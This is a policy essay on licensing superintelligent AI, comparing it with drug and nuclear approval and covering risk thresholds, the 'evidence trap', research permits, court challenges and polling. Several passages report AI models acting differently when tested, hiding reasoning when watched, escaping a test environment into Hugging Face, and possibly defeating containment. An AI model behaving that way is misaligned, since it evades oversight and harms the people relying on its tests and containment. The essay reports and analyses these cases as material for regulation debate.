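In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the US, when it was already on sale in Germany and many other countries. Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was too thin. By law, a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected, so she kept declaring the application incomplete while the company sent more material and complained to her superiors. Reports from Britain of nerve damage in patients made her more suspicious, and she asked for evidence that the drug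 was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. American doctors had meanwhile handed out trial samples, and the usual count of affected children in the US is 17.

Kelsey held thalidomide back without knowing that it harmed unborn children, because Merrell had not shown that it was safe. She would have had to do the same with a harmless drug backed by equally weak evidence. A refusal therefore reflects the state of the evidence, and defenders of licences that no developer can yet obtain slightly overstate their case when they treat it as a finding about the technology. Kelsey was still right to refuse, because Merrell had not properly looked for the harm and somebody had to insist that it did.

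Tegmark's law would also differ from his example, the FDA, which looks for any side effect, including ones nobody has listed. His law would list outcomes such as the overthrow of a government. A list of outcomes is broader than a list of injuries, but it still leaves out whatever its drafters failed to imagine.

### What the reactor regulator asks for

Nuclear reactors are a better model than drugs for a disaster that must not happen even once. A drug company can give a pill to thousands of people and count how many get sick, but no one can run ten thousand reactors until one melts down, so engineers calculate the risk instead. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, with the first formal frameworks for this kind of analysis.

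The method is to multiply along a chain of failures. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 100, and the last means of cooling fails one time in ten. The frequency of core damage by this route is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000 a year.

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the probabilities that the safeguards along each route to it will fail. They then add up all the routes they can find and compare the total with a target. The multiplication is only right if the safeguards fail independently, or if the engineers know how one failure affects the next. With AI, the safeguards might all fail together because the system itself is trying to get round them.

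Advocates of AI licensing disagree about what the target is. The confusion comes from several goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set for different events:

| Figure | What the Commission's goal limits | How advocates have quoted it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of other risks | A nearby resident's added risk of death, from accidents or from cancer | Miotti and Wasil: a chance below 0.1% of raising cancer risks |
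| 1 in 10,000 a year | Damage to one reactor's core | Tegmark: the legal limit for a meltdown |
| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | A large release of radioactive material from one reactor | Future of Life Institute, and Russell as Koch reports him: the risk of a meltdown |
| 1 in 10,000,000 a year | No matching goal | Russell in 2025: the acceptable chance of a meltdown |

The reasoning starts with the 0.1 per cent goal in the Commission's 1986 policy statement. As Wasil and colleagues point out in a footnote, this goal compares the reactor's risk with the risks people already run. In the 1980s an average American had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident in any year. A nearby reactor should add at most a thousandth of that, or 5 in 10 million. For cancer the limit is about 2 in a million. The core-damage figure is a subsidiary target that engineers can check more easily.

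These are policy goals, which is not quite what Tegmark told Ball, that the law requires a company to calculate a risk below one in 10,000 before it may start building. An applicant for a new design does have to submit a risk analysis, but it also has to satisfy many detailed engineering rules. The latest appeal to the nuclear model is closer to those rules. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026), a former safety lead at the company wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

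The core-damage target is also less strict than it sounds. The US has more than 90 reactors running, so if each only just met the target, a core would be damaged about once a century. A large release should be a hundred times rarer, because a reactor has a containment building. An AI system that has copied itself onto other people's computers has no obvious equivalent.

### Does a hard standard pay for safety research?

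Tegmark also claims that the standard would prompt the research needed to meet it. He guesses, without giving a source, that leading AI companies spend around 1 per cent on safety. Novartis, Pfizer and Moderna spend far more on clinical trials and safety, he says, because the first company with an approved drug makes a lot of money. He adds that safety researchers in a drug company have their colleagues' respect because they help the company win.

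*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why the incentive could work. At its core, drug regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next product.

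This comes from mathematical models and the history of the FDA, and does not measure how much safety spending the veto caused. The closest Carpenter and Ezell come to data on this is a study of what companies do after approval. The FDA often asks for further studies once a drug is on sale. For the drugs it approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments, or 31 per cent, five years later. Some of these studies take a long time, but companies do seem to work harder on the tests required for approval. Trials before approval also measure whether a drug works, so not all of their cost is safety spending.

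An AI licence has the strongest effect on research when it is just out of reach, and an unobtainable one might have hardly any effect. Suppose a licence is worth $100 billion to a company and a safety programme costs $1 billion. The programme is worth funding if it raises the company's chance of a licence by more than one percentage point. If the condition is so far beyond present science that the programme barely raises that chance, the company does better to spend the money on smaller models or on lobbying. Thalidomide's makers did not face this problem, because they knew what a trial was and could have run a better one.

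Russell says in Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that a company would go out of business if it held back its next system until it had solved the control problem, because its investors would not allow the delay. A rule that binds all the companies removes that penalty, even if it doesn't make safety research profitable.

### Three tests of an honest condition

These arguments support a licence that no developer can yet obtain only if its threshold is based on a judgement about acceptable risk, a competent examiner exists, and that examiner would grant the licence if given good evidence.

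For AI, the threshold depends a lot on how one derives it. Extinction would kill everyone, so its yearly probability is also each person's added risk of death. The Commission's limit of 5 in 10 million would therefore allow a one in two million risk of extinction each year. Comparing expected deaths gives a much lower limit. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, and society accepted a one in ten million chance of one each year, the same number of expected deaths would allow a yearly extinction risk of only one in 80 trillion. Russell's one in 100 million lies between the two.

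The exact figure matters less than it seems for now, because a developer whose own chief executive puts the risk at 10 per cent fails at either end of the range. It will become important when developers can argue that their risk falls within the range. A regulator that has published how it derived the figure will then find it harder to change the threshold to let an applicant in or keep one out.

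It is more doubtful that anyone could act as examiner. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and see it often enough to use statistics. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, and that AI has no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. In September 2026, the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez still saw an urgent need for better tools to measure safety (*Flying blind into the AI age*).

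OpenAI did not have to prove that its Astra model was safe before releasing it. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Under Tegmark's rule, Astra would have been refused a licence. That is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but an examiner who can never tell safe systems from unsafe ones would also refuse the safe ones indefinitely.

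Wasil and colleagues suggest a way to test the tools before relying on them. Testers could prepare 100 models, train an undisclosed number of them to follow instructions only when someone is watching, and ask the developer to identify those models from their internal workings. An examiner could score the results without knowing how to build a safe superintelligence.

The FDA has a good record of granting licences, even for thalidomide. In 1998 it approved the drug for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Russell seems similarly willing to let AI developers proceed. In February 2026 he told Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that a moratorium could be very short and that if somebody develops safe AGI tomorrow, "it's fine, go for it".

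Tegmark's position is less clear. He told Ball that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before people can control it, which suggests he would allow it afterwards. But in his closing statement he also objected that nobody could earn a living once it existed, and that humanity would be throwing away its hard-won power. A safety case cannot resolve the worry about jobs. The superintelligence statement his institute published also calls for strong public buy-in, which a developer cannot supply with evidence about its system. ControlAI's prohibition on AI that surpasses people is more clearly not a requirement to prove safety first, since it has no procedure for developers to apply for permission.

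### Proof that a system will never resist being turned off

The Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 requires this proof. But no level of acceptable risk, not even one in 100 million a year, requires proof that a failure will never happen. The Commission doesn't ask for proof that a core will never melt, and the FDA approves drugs that kill a few patients if they save enough others. When Ball said that aviation regulators don't make anyone prove that a plane won't crash, Tegmark agreed and said the government wants to know something like the number of flight hours between failures.

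The best defence of requiring proof is that the acceptable risk is too small for any practical amount of testing to demonstrate, so only proof would be strong enough evidence. This argument has some merit, but a proof is neither sufficient nor necessary for keeping the risk below a given number. A system with a valid proof could still get out of control if the specification describes resistance badly or someone tampers with the hardware, and a system that tried to resist inside a sealed facility might do no harm.

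The institute's table also removes the freedom Tegmark promised developers to meet the bound however they like, and the method it specifies is barely available. Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier systems in 2024. The most common work in the field proves only that a model's output stays the same when the input changes slightly.

As written, the condition fails the test of acceptable risk. It would pass if the developer had to show, by proof or any other means the examiner finds convincing, that the yearly chance of the system escaping shutdown and causing mass death is below a published figure. Aguirre's version of the tier, which requires a safety case, is already close to that. Developers might find the revised condition just as impossible to meet today, but the legislature could explain its basis.

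## The objection that the licence is a ban under another name

Opponents of these schemes doubt that any regulator would ever grant a licence under these conditions. Dean Ball made that case to Tegmark in the debate that Shapira moderated. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more, although he thinks such a system is unlikely to turn on people. He opposes a rule that would require some group's approval before anyone may build superintelligence.

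### Statements about turbine blades

Tegmark had compared AI with aircraft, and Ball answered that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive statements about parts, not proof that a plane won't crash. A manufacturer might state, for example, that the metal in a turbine blade has a certain chemistry, which meets a certain technical standard. It buys engines only from firms that meet standards of their own, some of which cover how information moves through the firm and who is responsible for risk. An inspector can check each of these statements, but nobody knows which parts of an AI system to inspect to confirm that it will not overthrow a government.

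Regulators could replace the negative condition with a number, such as a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe. This answers the logical complaint, since a developer could in principle show that a risk is low, but it is a weaker answer to the practical one. Reactor engineers can calculate a risk because they have seen thousands of pumps and valves fail, whereas no one has comparable data on how often a model would resist being shut down. Carpenter and Ezell call this problem Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put a sound probability on the outcomes. They count it among the reasons why drug-style approval, if copied too simply, would suit frontier AI badly.

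Ball also thinks regulators should gain some experience of a technology before they write standards for it, because standards written without that experience tend to be unrealistic and then hard to remove. His example is the FDA, whose trials measure a drug's average effect over a large population. That made sense when doctors thought of cancer as one disease. Treatments designed for a single patient fit that system poorly, but the companies that run the trials have an interest in keeping it. A statute that specifies a method, as the Future of Life Institute's table does with formal verification, carries the same danger, whereas one that specifies only an acceptable risk leaves developers free to change the method.

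### Harms without a fixed list

A drug reviewer looks for harm to the body, but a general-purpose model can write contracts, run experiments and plan a burglary, so its regulator would need either authority over almost everything or a very narrow remit. Ball doubts the remit would stay narrow, because industries that stood to lose from AI would add conditions, such as a rule that a model must not cause job losses.

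Ball compared two imaginary panels. In one, the Supreme Court votes on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. Ball wouldn't support a law creating this panel, but he wouldn't worry much about its results. He expects all nine justices would clear his imagined GPT-7, a model that is good for society but might displace some workers. In the other, union representatives and various interest groups also ask whether the model is good for the economy, and this panel might well block it.

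Tegmark agreed that this could happen. The people who signed his institute's statement on superintelligence had very different worries, including national security, workers' dependence on handouts and human dignity. The Senate data-centre bill already fits Ball's prediction, as it would let construction resume only once Congress had adopted policies to prevent AI from displacing workers.

The best protection against a disguised ban is a statute that lists the grounds for refusal and excludes all others. Such a list would have force because, as Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal challenges that American AI rules would face, courts have been able since a 1983 case about car safety to strike down a rule if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. An agency with authority only over loss of control could not lawfully refuse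 to license a model in order to protect jobs. Congress could add jobs to the list later, but it would have to do so in public. An official who privately cared about jobs could still find the safety case unconvincing, which is a reason to require written explanations.

Ball's related worry, that any definition of superintelligence would cover useful systems, looks stronger now that the Sanders–Casar bill has a full text. The sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, and it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the text also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. In their press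 release, the sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason is a libertarian magazine likely to dislike the bill, but its argument relies on the sponsors' words, and it is hard to see how the leading companies' present models would escape the ban.

### The evidence trap

Ball's most serious argument is that scientists can find out whether superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it and studying them in a confined setting. A law that forbids this work until a developer has shown that the system is safe creates an evidence trap, because the developer can never do the research needed to show it.

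Suppose that before Harrow, the imaginary developer, may train a top-tier system, it must show by testing that the system will accept being shut down. Harrow has no system to test, and it can't train one because it has no test results. It could test a smaller model and argue that the results carry over, but the regulator might reasonably ask how Harrow knows that a more capable system will behave the same way. The direct way to find out is to train the larger system. More money and better researchers would help Harrow meet an ordinary hard condition, but here they can only improve the indirect evidence.

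Whether a law contains the trap depends on what it demands at each stage:

| What the law demands | Can the developer gather the evidence? |
|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release only | Yes, by training the system and testing it in private |
| An approved plan before training, proof of safety before release | Yes, once the authority approves the plan |
| Proof of safety before training | Only from smaller or older systems |
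| A fixed limit on training compute | Only about systems below the limit, unless there is an exemption |
| A ban on possessing such a system | No, unless there is an exemption for research |

The Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 belongs in the second row, so it avoids the trap even though it asks for a proof that nobody can supply. Aguirre's table also avoids it, but his chapter asking for quantitative guarantees before development would put developers in the third row. Scher and colleagues' treaty limits compute, with possible exceptions for safety evaluations. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to the last row. Reason reports that under it nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, even internally. Without an exemption, a university laboratory would break the law by keeping such a system to study how to control it.

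Ball slightly overstates the problem. Researchers can learn a good deal without the dangerous system. They can study existing models, or hide a bad goal in a small model and check whether an examiner finds it. But a regulator would eventually want evidence about the system itself, and a law that leaves no way to get that evidence amounts to a ban.

One way to answer Ball's objection is a research permit. Tegmark, arguing that AI research needs rules too, mentioned biological laboratories, which have four safety levels, with special facilities and prior approval for the most dangerous work. Under a similar arrangement, Harrow could train a system in a sealed facility, with no customers and no internet connection, while inspectors watched. Harrow would have to show only that the system could not get out, which is easier than showing that it would be harmless if it did.

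The conditions may still not be easy to meet. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Unlike a specimen in a biological laboratory, a model might also work out how its containment works, and a thief could copy it in a few minutes and leave the original behind.

The other way out is to approve development in stages. Smith would have regulators require tests at regular intervals during training, as well as before release. They could also raise the permitted size step by step. Suppose developers may train up to 10²⁴ FLOP, want to reach 10²⁷, and may use three times as much compute at each step. The number of steps n follows from

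3ⁿ = 1,000, so n = ln 1,000 / ln 3 ≈ 6.3.

If each licence allowed a system three times as large as the last, a thousandfold increase would take seven approvals. These would take three and a half years with six-month reviews, or 14 years with two-year reviews. At each step the regulator would have evidence from a system a third as large, so it would never have to judge the whole increase at once.

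Staged approval works if behaviour changes gradually. If a system starts hiding its aims only once it is capable enough to recognise a test, the evidence from smaller systems would look fine until then, and perhaps afterwards. So staged approval gives honest developers a way to collect evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence will be good enough.

### Who gets to do the research

Ball also objects that if the law does let somebody build the forbidden system, the work would go to one specially sanctioned group, perhaps a cartel of governments, which would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He fears tyranny more than defeat by China. He imagines a small group that controls the technology, a middle class living off legal privileges, and a large underclass with little say, and he thinks licensing makes that outcome substantially more likely. Scher and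 colleagues do list a single, globally monitored project among their possible conditions for ending the halt.

Research permits for several laboratories would reduce this danger, especially if the laboratories had to share their safety results. Some danger would remain, because few organisations could afford the facilities.

An older version of the objection dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model and OpenAI was asking for licences. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that licensing would benefit established companies and fail to stop anyone else. Malicious developers would ignore it, and the cost of any given capability keeps falling. Training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the best open language models, was trained on 384 chips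 for 60 days, which they estimated cost under $1 million. Licensing would therefore delay the spread of a capability by a few years at most. It would also leave thousands of applications dependent on the same few models, with the same security flaws, and give a few firms great influence over what chatbots may say.

The point about cost still holds for any fixed level of capability, but it is weaker for the top tier, because sixteen H100 chips would need about two thousand years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A government can find the companies that train at that scale. Koonin (2026) is more pessimistic in *Regulating AI Development*, writing that a bedroom can now be a laboratory and that a company could respond to strict supervision by moving abroad or publishing its model. Copying or adapting a model in a bedroom is realistic, but training a leading one there is much less so. The threat to move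 is more credible, and it applies to any strict national rule.

If a licence gains only a few years, someone who wants that time for safety research would not regard it as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against a licence that its supporters present as a permanent solution.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank, issued a statement responding to the announcement of the Sanders–Casar bill (ITIF, 2026). ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, said that the benefits of AI are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He wants safety research, testing and security work to proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. He also said that a ban would give China a strategic advantage, because China would continue development.

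Castro criticised an explicit ban and did not discuss licences, but a licence that no American company could get would harm patients and businesses just as much while it lasted. Letting safety research run alongside development avoids the evidence trap completely, but it does not require a company to wait if the research falls behind.

Tegmark answers the point about China by distinguishing two races. He argues that countries can compete for economic and military strength with AI tools they control, but that a race to build something nobody can control is suicidal, and the Chinese Communist Party would not let a company enter it. His evidence is thin, mostly a story from Elon Musk, who said he had warned Chinese officials in 2023 and they had looked unhappy. If Tegmark is wrong, only an international agreement would address Castro's point.

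### A ban that nobody has to defend

A critic who accepts all of these replies can still object that the licence keeps a technology off the market for years without anyone having to argue that it should be. When a legislature bans a technology openly, its members vote on the ban, give reasons and answer to voters, and opponents can challenge the ban in court. When it creates a licence that no one can obtain, its members can say that they voted for safety standards, and an agency then refuses applications one at a time. Each refusal concerns one company's evidence, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess officials on technical questions.

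A licence can amount to a ban without bad faith, because its drafters might not know that no developer can yet meet its conditions. Ho and co-authors, writing in the George Washington Law Review, warn that lawyers may propose AI rules that are technically impossible.

If the law's sponsors admit before the vote that no developer can yet meet the condition, defenders can fairly say that nothing is hidden. The objection is justified when the sponsors describe the law as ordinary licensing, or when the agency responsible for licences stops making decisions. Intentions are hard to prove, so it helps to look at how courts and trade panels have dealt with the problem elsewhere.

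### The European halt on genetically modified crops

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Union had stopped approving genetically modified crops. European law did not ban the crops. Companies submitted risk assessments, and the authorities were supposed to decide case by case. But in June 1999 five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) had declared that they would try to block new approvals until the Union had rules on labelling and tracing. The Union approved no new crops for several years, although it denied that there was a moratorium.

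A WTO panel found in 2006 that the EU had in effect suspended approvals of genetically modified products from June 1999 to August 2003. It relied on a declaration by five member governments, officials' statements and the histories of individual applications, which kept stalling at the same points. WTO rules on food safety and plant health require governments to complete approval procedures without undue delay, and the panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined.

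The Union had argued that the science was still developing and new legislation was on its way. The panel did not accept this as a reason to leave applications undecided in general. If the evidence was insufficient, the authorities could have decided on that basis, including by refusing applications. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale.

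An AI agency that examined Harrow's safety case and rejected it with reasons would probably pass this test, even if it had rejected every previous applicant, but an agency that left the case undecided until politicians felt more comfortable would fail. The test works well for identifying officials who refuse to decide, but it would not detect a condition deliberately made impossible to meet.

### Gun permits and the problem of discretion

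In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the US Supreme Court struck down a condition of New York's licence to carry a handgun in public. Applicants had to show "proper cause", which meant a special need to defend themselves. A resident with a clean record who only wanted a handgun for general protection could not get a licence.

In a footnote, the majority said it was not casting doubt on the laws of 43 states that give a permit to anyone who meets set criteria, such as passing a background check or taking a safety course. Officials there apply narrow, objective and definite standards. But the majority added that "any permitting scheme can be put toward abusive ends", and it did not rule out challenges where long waits or exorbitant fees keep ordinary people from exercising their right.

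By this standard, "alignment with human values" looks like a bad condition, because an official has to form an opinion about it. A published limit on yearly risk looks better, although officials would still have to judge the evidence. The comparison is limited because the Court was protecting a constitutional right, and a government can usually set much harsher conditions on activities that nobody has a right to do.

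### Is there a right to train a model?

If developers have such a right, it probably comes from the First Amendment, which protects speech. Mark and Scher think it likely covers training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it likely doesn't cover model weights, which only instruct a machine. It probably also covers text that people produce with a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

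If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is safer in court than a ban. An outright ban on development would come close to a classic prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech in advance. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

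According to Mark and Scher, a licensing law is an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if it has four safeguards. The standards must be clear, decisions must be prompt, courts must be able to review them, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal.

The last safeguard is a serious problem for these schemes, because they put the burden of proof on the developer. If a court insisted on that safeguard, the regulator would have to show that Harrow's system was dangerous. While the evidence is thin, the regulator would often lose, and the licence would no longer work as a ban.

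There are two ways around this. The safeguards don't apply to rules that are neutral about content, and Mark and Scher think that tests for behaviour such as scheming or seeking power could count as neutral. A test of whether a model gives out instructions for biological weapons is harder to describe that way, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack, so a risk that has not yet materialised can be enough. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons more persuasive than the risk of loss of control. Scher also worked on the treaty draft, so this advice comes from people who want restrictions to survive in court.

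Mark and Scher are also worried about speed. A major federal rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another review of up to 90 days. That is up to 240 days, not counting drafting. Asking applicants for new kinds of information can require separate approvals that take more than 200 days. If researchers found a sound safety test tomorrow, the old condition could stay in force for a year or so while the agency went through these steps. They want Congress to exempt the AI agency from much of this process. But public comment is one of the places where someone could point out that a proposed condition is impossible to meet, so a faster process would also make it easier to impose a hidden ban.

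### Fable, Mythos and the unpublished framework

The US government controlled the release of AI models in the summer of 2026 without a licensing law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Mythos had caused alarm since April because of its hacking abilities.

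On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime.

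OpenAI waited only 12 days for clearance, which is quick for a regulator. But there were no public criteria, so outsiders could not tell what OpenAI had shown to get it, or what Anthropic would have had to show to keep its models available. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of this administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that nobody can check. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and outsiders cannot tell whether the restriction was justified or retaliatory. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

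Even a licence that no developer could obtain would be an improvement on this point, if its conditions were public and the agency had to give reasons. Anthropic could then have read the condition, seen which part it had failed and asked a judge whether the agency had applied it honestly.

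## Open ban, strict licence or reachable conditions

A legislature has to pass a licence condition before any developer can read it. In the US this becomes more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although the White House could still be unreceptive to their bills, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A law on the most capable AI would therefore need votes from members who want quite different things. Conditional wording is one way to win those votes, because members who expect opposite results can vote for the same text.

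### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, released by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It says the prohibition should not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

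The petition drew an unusually mixed group of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 800 people had signed by the launch, and over 100,000 more signed soon after.

Some signatories published comments that disagree with one another. Bengio wrote about what scientists must work out to advance safely toward superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary and preferred controllable tools. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt took "superintelligence" to mean AI that imitates humans and makes money from advertising, which a safety test would hardly address. Stuart Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for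 adequate safety measures, although the sentence he signed contains the word "prohibition".

Dean Ball's objections to a ban apply to the statement too, since somebody would have to define superintelligence and decide who may do the research. The two conditions are also loose, because the institute did not say which scientists count, how many of them make a consensus, or how anyone would measure buy-in. It is fair for a petition, unlike a draft law, to leave these details to legislators, but they would then have to settle the points on which the signatories differ.

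A developer could also meet one of the two conditions without the other. In Pew Research Center surveys published in 2015, 88 per cent of American scientists but only 37 per cent of the American public said that genetically modified food was safe to eat. On those figures, the crops would have passed a test of scientific consensus but failed one of public buy-in. An AI developer could likewise have a sound safety case and still be denied permission.

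### Agreeing without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named agreements like this in his 1995 *Harvard Law Review* article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. One person may want to protect an endangered species because nature has rights and another because the species might yield a medicine, and both can vote for the same protection without settling who is right. Sunstein thought this was often good because it lets people with deep differences live under common rules, and because those who lose a decision are not also told that their whole outlook is wrong.

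Sunstein also described agreements in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Constitutions contain many of these. The superintelligence statement combines both kinds of agreement. Its signatories agree that nobody should build superintelligence now, and their different reasons do little harm. They also agree on an abstract standard for a future case, but they have only postponed the argument about what that standard requires.

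Governments face a similar problem with treaties. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that governments hesitate to join a treaty when they cannot predict how its benefits will be distributed, because they might be stuck with a bad bargain. A fixed term works like insurance, because each government can see how things turn out and then try to renegotiate for better terms. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. Renegotiation takes time and effort, so she expected governments to choose this arrangement only when they are unsure enough about the future.

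A relaxation condition can attract hesitant signatories in much the same way. Suppose two legislators look 20 years ahead, and each gives one point to every year of prohibition while superintelligence is unsafe. Legislator A expects developers to prove it safe after five years and subtracts one point for each further year of prohibition. Legislator B doesn't expect anyone to prove it safe within the 20 years.

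- Under an open ban that lasts the whole period, A expects 5 − 15 = −10 points and votes no. B expects 20 points and votes yes.
- Under a ban that ends when developers prove safety, A expects 5 points and votes yes. B still expects 20 points and also votes yes.

If A turns out to be right, B's response will depend on why B voted for the ban. If B cared only about safety, B was wrong about a fact and can accept the result. But if B also objected to superintelligence because of jobs or human dignity, B has lost 15 years of prohibition that seemed certain and has a strong motive to find fault with the evidence.

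A safety condition is harder to apply than the time limits in Koremenos's treaties, because everyone can see when 25 years have passed, but people have to judge whether a safety condition has been met. That vagueness makes the text easier to sign, but it also lets every signatory dispute later whether the condition has been met.

### What the polls compare

Polls have found more support for safety requirements than for bans. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 87 per cent said they would support a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent would outlaw AI that is smarter than humans. So at least 27 per cent backed the proof requirement but not the ban, and conditional wording could add these people to a coalition.

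Rethink Priorities, a research group, had found a similar gap when it surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023. About 70 per cent thought a body like the Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI, while 51 per cent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. In earlier YouGov polls, 58 to 61 per cent had supported a pause. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure.

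| Poll | Sample | What people were asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A pause on some AI research | 51% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same | Regulation like the FDA's | 70% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | The same | Making developers prove safety before release | 87% |
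| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if development slows | 80% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% |

The last figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI after proof with people who would never accept it, so it shows the size of the two groups together but not which is larger. In the same poll, only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation.

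None of these pollsters seems to have told respondents that no developer could currently provide the proof. Some of the 87 per cent in Britain might have hesitated if they had known that the law would keep new systems off the market for years, and others might have liked the law more. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also campaign for the restrictions they asked about. All of these polls predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which have probably changed opinion.

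### The case for saying "ban"

Some campaigners would give up those extra supporters for a clearer law. *Taking control*, which ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti co-wrote in 2023, allowed an exception for developers with evidence of safety. His group's British bill makes no such exception for superintelligence.

The argument for a ban is that a licence makes superintelligence a legitimate goal. Investors can fund a company that is applying for permission, and its lawyers can spend years persuading the agency to relax a numerical limit or accept a weaker test. Getting a legislature to repeal a ban in public would be much harder. Criminal law bans some activities outright because lawmakers do not want anyone to prepare for them.

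Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute declined to sign the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. In Time that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. His colleagues' draft treaty is more flexible because it lists conditions that might end the halt.

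Representative Greg Casar repeated his call for a ban on 30 November 2026, after Amodei published his latest proposals. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, as Common Dreams reports. Senator Sanders said that when you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes instead of easing up on the gas pedal. Read literally, Casar's statement would permit a very powerful system that people could control. His bill is stricter, because it bans any AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, whether or not people can control it. Even supporters of an open ban seem to find a condition useful when they have to explain the ban in a sentence.

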